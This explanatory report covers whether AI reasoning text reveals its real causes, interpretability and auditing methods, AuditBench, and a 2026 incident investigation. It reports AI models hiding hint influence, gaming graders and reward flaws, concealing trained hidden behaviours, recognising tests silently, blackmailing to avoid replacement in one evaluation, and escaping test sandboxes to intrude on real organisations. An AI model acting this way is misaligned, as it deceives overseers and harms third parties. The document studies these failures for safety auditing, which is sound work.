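A language model chooses each token by making a *forward pass*, in which the whole text so far goes through the network's layers once. Each chosen token becomes part of the input to every later pass. A reasoning model writes some working before its answer. Developers strengthen this habit with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The reward usually depends on the answer, not on whether the working accurately describes the model's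 computation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the company is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the written reasoning.

The text can still help the model reach its answer. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. The model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next pass. Suppose the agent has to tell the applicant her last day to appeal. It writes that 3 March plus 28 days is 31 March, then that this is a Tuesday, and its reply gives her until Tuesday 31 March.

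An engineer can test whether the reply depended on the working by changing "31 March" to "30 March" in it and letting the model continue from there. If the reply now gives 30 March, the model was using the working. If it still gives 31 March, the date came from somewhere else. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests like this for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), cutting the working short or inserting mistakes. How much the answers depended on the working varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less.

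### What the text can leave out

The letter is also input to every forward pass, so anything in it can affect the reply through the activations without appearing in the written reasoning. If the applicant's angry tone makes the agent less helpful, nothing ensures that the written reasoning will mention it.

Models can also write a good argument for an answer that they produced for another reason. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) biased models' answers to multiple-choice questions, either by first showing examples in which the right answer was always (A) or by adding a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern or suggestion.

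This is the basis of the usual test for faithfulness:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question. It answers B.
2. They ask again with a hint inserted, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. Everything else stays the same.
3. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions using the hint.

Step 3 needs a correction because random sampling sometimes changes an answer even without the hint. Suppose there are four options, and 20% of the answers switch to the hinted option while 4% switch to the other two options combined. Random switching seems to send about 2% of the answers to each option, so the hint caused about 18 of the 20 points, or 90% of the switches to the hinted option. If 36% of the texts mention the hint, the corrected rate is 0.36/0.90, or 40%.

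Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For hints that raised a safety concern, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 20% and 29%. Claude's unfaithful texts were on average longer than its faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Faithfulness was also lower on harder questions.

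More reinforcement learning raised faithfulness at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model in environments with a flaw that let it earn rewards for wrong answers. The model used the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments its text mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

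These rates determine how much an investigator can learn from silence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced an answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention it. If texts mention hints that mattered 25% of the time and never mention hints that didn't, the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

If texts mentioned influential hints 80% of the time, the same omission would cut the chance that the hint influenced the answer to about 17%. In either case, a mention of the hint is much stronger evidence than an omission.

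### Useful evidence or a poor explanation

A model needs no working to copy a professor's answer, so tests that use hints of this kind may be weak evidence about tasks in which the working matters. The evaluator METR made this objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) and tested models with hints that took calculation to exploit. The models then almost always showed the calculation in their text.

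*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with about 40 authors from AI companies, universities and government institutes, gives the general argument for why written reasoning can reveal what a model is doing. On hard enough tasks, a model has to write because it cannot fit all the steps into its forward passes. On easier tasks, it may still tend to write out its reasons even though it doesn't have to. The paper calls this a fragile opportunity for safety, because more reinforcement learning could make the text harder to read, training the text to look good could stop it from reflecting the computation, and new designs might let models reason without words. It asks developers to measure how informative the text is and publish the results.

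Fazl Barez, Tung-Yu Wu and colleagues (2025) took the opposing side in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They found that about a quarter of recent papers on the technique treated written reasoning as an explanation of the model, which worried them. They argued that the text will usually be at best a partial account, because many parts of a network work in parallel while a text is a single line of steps. They also described silent corrections, in which the written reasoning contains an error but the answer is right. If the agent wrote that the deadline was 30 March and then correctly told the applicant 31 March, the reply could not have followed from the stated step. They wanted researchers to test explanations by intervening on the computation before anyone relied on them in medicine or law.

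The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. Korbak and colleagues conceded that written reasoning is an imperfect record, and Barez and colleagues did not propose discarding it. They had different uses in mind. Someone searching a million runs for signs of trouble benefits from any written reasoning that reveals a problem, even if most problems never appear in it. But a refused applicant has only one run, and written reasoning that omits the decisive factor three times in four is a bad answer for her.

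The lender's wrong deadline falls somewhere in between. If the working includes a remark that postal applicants have only 14 days, an investigator has a lead to check against the saved policy, so the text is worth keeping in the log. The remark still can't establish what caused the error, because the model might have produced the 14 first and then the remark to go with it.

### Shorter reasoning in 2026

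The measurements that Korbak and colleagues asked for now exist for some models, and the trend is downwards. OpenAI tests its models with a suite that Melody Guan and colleagues (2025) developed in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A model does a task, and a second model reads its text and answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether an inserted hint influenced its answer. Researchers know the truth from their own experiments. The score combines two rates:

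score = share of influenced answers the reader identifies × share of uninfluenced answers it clears

If the reader identifies 80% of the influenced answers and correctly labels 90% of the rest as uninfluenced, the score is 0.72. A reader that calls every answer influenced scores zero. The score measures how much a reader can infer from the text, which is not quite the same as faithfulness, but it falls when the text leaves out the real cause.

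Guan and colleagues found that training hardly changed the average score of the models they followed, though the score fell on some tasks that need little reasoning. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored substantially lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's text was less informative than Sol's at most lengths of reasoning, but most of the overall gap arose because Astra's texts are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. On three sets of tasks, the gap largely closed when researchers compared longer texts of equal length.

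Two other sets were more troubling. In one, a set of health questions called Patient Opinion, the inserted change shifted the mix of Astra's answers, but the reasoning text contained a rationale that looked independent of the change. Longer texts did not help. This is the pattern Turpin and colleagues saw in 2023, now in a far more capable model. On the same questions, though, Astra's final answers mentioned the inserted change more often than Sol's did. An investigator should therefore read the reply as well as the reasoning, and not assume that the private text reveals more about what influenced the answer.

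Some of the differences came from the reader rather than the models. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader, and staff found cases where it misjudged the order of events in a long text or treated harmless experiments as suspicious. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a similar assessment by Anthropic, raised the related concern that when a model judges others from its own family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

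OpenAI attributed the decline partly to a reduced need to write out reasoning. Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks a model can do this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need. This weakens the first of Korbak and colleagues' two reasons, because fewer tasks now require a model to write out its steps.

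Anthropic saw something similar in April 2026, when its researchers had Claude Mythos Preview continue tasks in which earlier steps had already compromised a piece of research. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, a late version continued compromising the work in 7% of cases, against 3% for the older Opus 4.6. The blog monkfrom.earth reports that when Mythos Preview did this, its reasoning did not match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. These mismatch rates cover only the few runs that went wrong in a test setup, so they do not describe ordinary use, but those are the runs whose reasons an investigator would most want to know. Anthropic also noted that Mythos Preview can do substantially more within a single forward pass, where it writes nothing.

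Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak, has since written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for written reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI accepted that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading this text.

### Testing a stated reason

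The lender can run a small faithfulness test on the agent's text. Suppose the agent also decides which letters to pass to an officer for a second look. It held back this applicant's letter, and in its working it gave the size of her debt as the reason. She had also mentioned her neighbourhood, and a reviewer suspects that this counted against her.

The reviewer runs the agent 200 times on the original letter and 200 times on a copy without the neighbourhood. The agent passes on the original in 30% of runs and the copy in 50%. The standard error of the difference is

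√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The neighbourhood therefore lowers her chance by about 20 percentage points, plus or minus nine. If none of the 200 texts on the original letter mentions the neighbourhood, the reviewer has shown that the stated reasons are incomplete, without needing access to the weights.

She still can't say that the neighbourhood was the reason in the logged run. In 100 runs on the original letter, the agent would hold back 70 times, compared with about 50 times if the letter didn't mention the neighbourhood. Assuming that the mention never prevented a hold, it made the difference in about 20 of the 70 holds, or 29%. More reruns would make that percentage more precise, but they wouldn't show whether the neighbourhood made the difference in the logged run. To learn more about that run, someone would have to recompute its activations from the saved text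 and trace the neighbourhood's effect through the network.

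## Inspecting a model's internal computation

If the lender has the agent's weights, the reviewer can recompute every activation from the saved text of the run in which the agent held back the applicant's letter. The result is an enormous table of unlabelled numbers. She can use interpretability methods to label some of them, and then has to test whether the labels are correct.

A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers usually save this list at one layer and call it an *activation vector*. In a large model it has thousands of entries, but three are enough to show how the methods work.

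### Probes

A *probe* is a simple formula that detects one chosen concept in an activation vector. The reviewer could build one for the neighbourhood like this:

1. She collects letters that mention a poor neighbourhood and makes a copy of each without the mention.
2. She runs the agent on all of them and saves the activation vector at one layer, at the last token of each letter.
3. She averages each group. Suppose the letters with the mention average (0.8, 0.1, 0.5) and the copies average (0.2, 0.1, 0.1).
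4. She subtracts the second average from the first and gets (0.6, 0, 0.4), the direction in which the mention moves the activations.

To score the logged letter, she multiplies its vector by this direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. If the vector is (0.7, 0.3, 0.4), the score is 0.42 + 0 + 0.16 = 0.58. The two group averages score 0.68 and 0.16. The letter's score is above their midpoint of 0.42, so the probe puts the letter in the group with the mention.

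She can test the probe on letters she kept out of steps 1 to 4 to measure its error rate. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls the probe "the dumbest possible technique", but simple methods like it have been hard to beat. The edited copies matter because if she had compared letters from poor areas with other people's letters, and the first group happened to write longer ones, her probe might have detected length.

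Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is in the activations. Any model that has read the letter probably encodes the neighbourhood there, whether or not it affects the decision.

### Steering

To find out whether the agent uses the information, the reviewer has to change it and watch the output. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

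h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activation vector, d is the direction and α sets the strength. With α = −0.5, the logged letter's vector becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0.4) − (0.3, 0, 0.2) = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2). Its probe score falls to 0.32, below the line.

Suppose she runs the agent 200 times this way and it passes the letter to an officer in 48% of runs instead of 30%. Deleting the neighbourhood from the letter had raised the rate to 50%, so the direction seems to account for most of the neighbourhood's effect. She also needs a control, adding a random vector of the same length. If that raised the rate to 45%, she would have learned only that disturbing the network makes the agent more lenient.

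Steering also lets her test what the agent would have done in the logged run without the direction, which reruns could not settle. She feeds in the text up to the token where the agent chose between "hold" and "pass". Suppose the probability of "hold" was 0.70 there, and it falls to 0.52 when she removes the direction. Suppose also that the software picks "hold" whenever its random draw is below that probability, and the seed shows that the draw was 0.61. Then the agent would have passed the letter on without the direction. This test requires an exact replay, and it leaves out any influence the neighbourhood had on the agent's earlier working, which she has held fixed.

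In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a real use of the method. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had identified them as tests. Researchers calculated the difference in activations between prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user" and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then seemed to stop identifying the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again.

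### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering need a concept to start from, so researchers use a second, simple network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to look for concepts nobody has specified. They turned to it because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic's team wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

The autoencoder takes in an activation vector and turns it into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of which are zero. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. In an early case, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Training makes this total as small as possible:

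(squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The second term pushes the autoencoder to use few features. Take a vector with two entries, (0.71, 0.71), and three features: "debt" with direction (1, 0), "late" with direction (0, 1) and "overdue debt" with direction (0.71, 0.71). The first two features, each at strength 0.71, rebuild the vector exactly and make the second term λ × 1.42. The third, at strength 1, also rebuilds it exactly but makes the term only λ × 1, so training favours it.

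If the autoencoder's list of features had no room for a third, it would have reported two separate concepts. Whether "overdue debt" is one concept or two therefore depends partly on how the researchers set up the autoencoder. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found them quite good at suggesting unexpected explanations. The autoencoders were worse than probes and steering at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

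### Why a label is a hypothesis

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. A person or another model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and proposes a name. The name summarises those passages and may not fit others. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no connection to religion.

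A label can also fit every input that activates a unit and still miss the unit's effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in the open model Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" to the model's prediction, both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John who wrote a Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so anyone who relied on it would have missed this effect.

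Individual feature labels need checking even when average scores are good. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and the usual summary scores often did not distinguish these autoencoders from ones trained on real models.

A feature's label is more credible when it passes tests it could have failed. The simplest test is to predict from the label alone when the feature will be active on new text. A stronger test is to change the feature's activation and see whether the output changes as the label implies. Researchers can also check whether a different kind of method gives the same answer, or look for the feature's cause in the training data.

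### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's newest method writes its labels as prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives one activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description of it, under 500 tokens long.
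2. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to produce h from it.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to h, while ordinary training improves the reconstructor.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance of the vectors from their mean)

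If the vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean, and the rebuilt vectors lie at an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the share of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the reconstruction improved. So the researchers started both copies off on English summaries. Later they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did almost as well with the altered text. This suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

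That still doesn't show that a description captures anything the model uses, so the researchers tried steering the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it tends to follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

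The edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, which made odd answers much more common, more so than a random vector did. Neither word names a kind of number, so the edit probably affected something that comes before the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

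The training data provided another check on the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, and before any plausible clue in the message. The team suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but not the answers, and later found such examples.

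The descriptions also contain many false claims, which the researchers call *confabulation*. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. More training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true.

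An auditor can check claims about a text by reading it, but she wants claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are harder to check. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some descriptions of its internal computation referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought that it had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. The descriptions also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each sparse feature contributed to an answer, supported this.

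Generating descriptions also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per activation, describing one layer of a 50,000-token run would take 25 million tokens of text. The verbalizer is itself a language model whose computation nobody can follow, and it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A probe is much less able to do this because it only performs a single multiplication and sum.

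### What the activations showed and the text did not

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, researchers read descriptions of its activations during training. The instructions for one task prohibited macros, shortcuts that run stored instructions. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Its text gave no reason. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who take the case from the model's system card, the descriptions referred to a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it.

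A reader of the log could have caught the false statement, because the script contained both the macro and the denial. But the log alone could not show whether the label was careless or an attempt to fool a grader. The descriptions favour the second explanation, but they come from one transcript and a method that confabulates, so a careful auditor would also want a steering test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied unspoken test awareness more systematically. In 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, they chose 50 random tokens from each reply and had another model judge whether the description at each token referred to a test. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model 97% of the time.

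By this measure, test awareness exceeded 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. The model mentioned one in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation, where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on 50 transcripts of real coding work and flagged two (4%), which they treat as an approximate noise floor. Both flags were understandable, since the transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. Two in 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with 6% of its transcripts flagged might be no different from ordinary use.

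Counting a mention at any one of 50 tokens also magnifies small errors. If one description in 1,200 wrongly mentioned a test, the chance of at least one wrong mention across the 50 tokens would be 1 − (1,199/1,200)⁵⁰, or about 4%.

Nobody can observe whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked that their measure changed as expected. Steering towards test awareness raised it in all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, although several differences were within the noise. The measure is useful for comparing evaluations, but a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognised a fifth of them as tests. In the blackmail scenario, the score was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, because 50 random tokens from a long reply often missed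 the passage that mentioned it.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models which often reason about how they are being assessed respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An auditor who finds test awareness should trust the test result less, but she can't tell from the awareness alone whether the result overstates or understates how well the model behaves in real use.

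### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

*AuditBench*, published by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in February 2026, is the broadest test so far of whether these methods help an investigator, which is a separate question from whether they work. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others appear only in certain settings, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only praise to people who work at Anthropic.

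The researchers taught each behaviour to some models through chat transcripts that demonstrated it, and to others through 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The lighter method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stronger one also used the model's earlier confessions as examples of what not to write. Combining 14 behaviours, two teaching methods and two kinds of secrecy training produced 56 models.

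The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool.

| What the investigator had | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
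| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of ready-made test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the weights. *Text completion* gives the target plain text to continue outside the chat format, where its secrecy training may not apply. Another tool has the target write what a user would say next, and *prefilling* supplies the first words of the target's reply. All three helped only when another model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

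There were five white-box tools: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, models trained to answer questions about an activation (*activation oracles*), and a method that reads off which word the model would predict from a middle layer. Their value depended heavily on how the target had learned its secret:

| How the target learned the behaviour | Secrecy training | Average effect of the white-box tools |
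|---|---|---|
| Documents | Lighter | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations | Lighter | Little change, at about 34% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

The gain in the first row somewhat understates how well most of the tools did, because the average includes steering towards honesty, which scored 11 points below chat alone on those models. The other four tools must have averaged about 51%, but text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. Each row also covers only 14 models, so one behaviour can change an average a lot. The investigator found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with activation oracles. That difference on a single model adds 5.8 points to the tool's average for the row.

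No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger secrecy training. Nobody knows which of the four classes a naturally misaligned model would resemble most.

### Why good evidence did not help the investigator

Some of the tools surfaced the right evidence, but the investigator still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. The most obvious cause was that the investigator didn't use the tools. It never called text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

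Some tools also misled the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, which the investigator then pursued. Investigators that read the summaries of test scenarios questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. In half of these runs, their questions tested ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which investigators with chat alone almost never raised.

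The last difficulty, coming up with the right hypothesis, is the one that better tools are least likely to remove. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competition problems, which are a strong clue to anyone who already knows about the cheating. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never guessed it. Checking a hypothesis against evidence is much easier than inventing one, and the investigator did not get from these features to a hypothesis specific enough to check.

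Prose descriptions of a model's activations might narrow this gap because they can state an idea outright. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scores its answers. The model had learned about those biases from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Investigators with the descriptions worked out the cause of its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when investigators could search the documents the model had learned from, they found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the descriptions gave them no advantage.

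AuditBench is also a limited guide to future audits. Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of December 2026, which might use the same tools better. The behaviours in AuditBench were also added to a finished model. Such additions tend to leave readable traces in the activations, so behaviours that emerge gradually over a whole training run may be harder to find.

### The dispute over how far this can go

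In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work on the approach had produced little of practical use. They said this was to be expected because large networks are complex systems, like the weather or a brain, and a description short enough for a person to grasp will leave out most of what they do. They recommended studying patterns across the whole network, as a meteorologist studies fronts and pressure without following each molecule.

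By the end of that year Nanda, one of the field's best-known researchers, had given up part of the same ambition. He told his audience that the Sonnet 4.5 result had come from subtracting one set of activations from another, and that the aim of near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to it. His team now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and uses whatever method does best on the task. He still thinks interpretability is needed, for example to show whether a model caught planting a security flaw in a company's monitoring code was confused or had a worse motive.

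One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's written account of the change, objected that important discoveries rarely start from a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used. The objection is fair, but nobody claims that Nanda's approach should be the only one.

Anthropic's team moved in the same direction, partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, which makes the need for monitors that read activations directly more urgent. Black-box methods did best on AuditBench, but their lead depends on what models reveal in their text, so it could shrink if models write less.

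Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2% to 4%. He warns that these figures depend on the threshold for a weak activation and on what counts as one job.

The November work tested these claims more rigorously. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the description reversed 73% of the damage from removing the neuron that could be repaired. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron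 adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues had shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder. If that holds widely, researchers could study a model directly, without the errors and arbitrary choices that a sparse autoencoder introduces.

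Most of the objections concern what this implies. Nanda called Cammarata's essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*) and thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. A reply by inneratom-ai, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises about twentyfold. Each neuron may be easier to name in a larger model, but following a computation means tracking many more of them.

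Readable neurons help an auditor a good deal by making hypotheses easier to form and test. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection applies less to labels for individual neurons than to a full explanation of why the agent held back a particular letter.

### What an inspector can certify

An inspector can sign specific, positive findings about a particular model file. The reviewer of the lender's agent could state that the neighbourhood is present in the activations at a given layer, that removing it raises the rate of passing on the letter from 30% to 48%, and that a random change of the same size does not raise it. Another inspector with the same file and inputs could repeat the test. The reviewer could also certify a probe as a monitor by reporting how many known cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

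A certificate that a model has no hidden aim is out of reach. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of one at 10%, searches with white-box tools and finds nothing. If her tools would find it 46.9% of the time, as on AuditBench's easiest class, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.531) / (0.1 × 0.531 + 0.9) ≈ 5.6%

On the hardest class, where the average across all tools was 22.2%, it falls only to about 8%. Both figures are generous because they assume she never raises a false alarm. AuditBench can't be used to estimate how often she would, since every model in it has a hidden behavior and the investigator always has to make ten guesses. Amodei's MRI scan for AI would need far higher detection rates, measured on problems that nobody had planted.

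The search would also cover only the places she looked. In the Haiku 3.5 experiment, descriptions of activations from just before the model's midpoint included the bias the model was exploiting. Descriptions from a layer two thirds of the way through included some of its odd habits but not the bias behind them.

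## Investigating an incident with logs, experiments and interpretability

During cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, four Claude models that should have been working inside closed simulations reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic explained the intrusions in July, then gave a different explanation in September and published the evidence that led to the change.

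In each evaluation, the model had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, on a simulated network. An outside firm called Irregular had built the test environments. The prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments online. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is usual when testers measure what a model can do.

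### Finding the runs

Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, staff had found three incidents involving six runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

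Logs were enough to establish what the model did. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took 1,881 numbered actions in its run. Investigators could see from the transcript that it reached the internet at action 30, settled on a harmful plan between actions 60 and 69, and carried it out at around action 1,400. Anthropic could then tell the affected organisations what had happened to them without examining the model's activations.

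But some of these logs had existed since April. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Several other organisations had similar incidents that summer. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure "was that they weren't being monitored".

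The July search also missed an incident. Anthropic wanted to publish quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the runs in which a model might have had internet access, but the agent left out a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, the evaluator that was going to investigate independently. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This incident was not among the 141,006 runs reviewed in July, so reading those runs more carefully would not have found it.

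Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding all four incidents again is useful but limited evidence that the search works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts wouldn't help much, because it would almost never include incidents this rare. Anthropic could better estimate the share of incidents the search catches by planting invented ones among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

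### How the written reasoning misled Anthropic

The transcripts included the models' written reasoning, and in July Anthropic used it to explain their behaviour. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026, which it took to be made up. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but usually treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model wrote that it had reached a real company, and stopped.

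Anthropic concluded that the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without prompting.

Anthropic had established that the models wrote that they were in a simulation, but not that this was why they attacked. That explanation was a sensible first guess, since the prompts had told the models something false about the internet, but a model that was going to attack anyway might have written the same thing.

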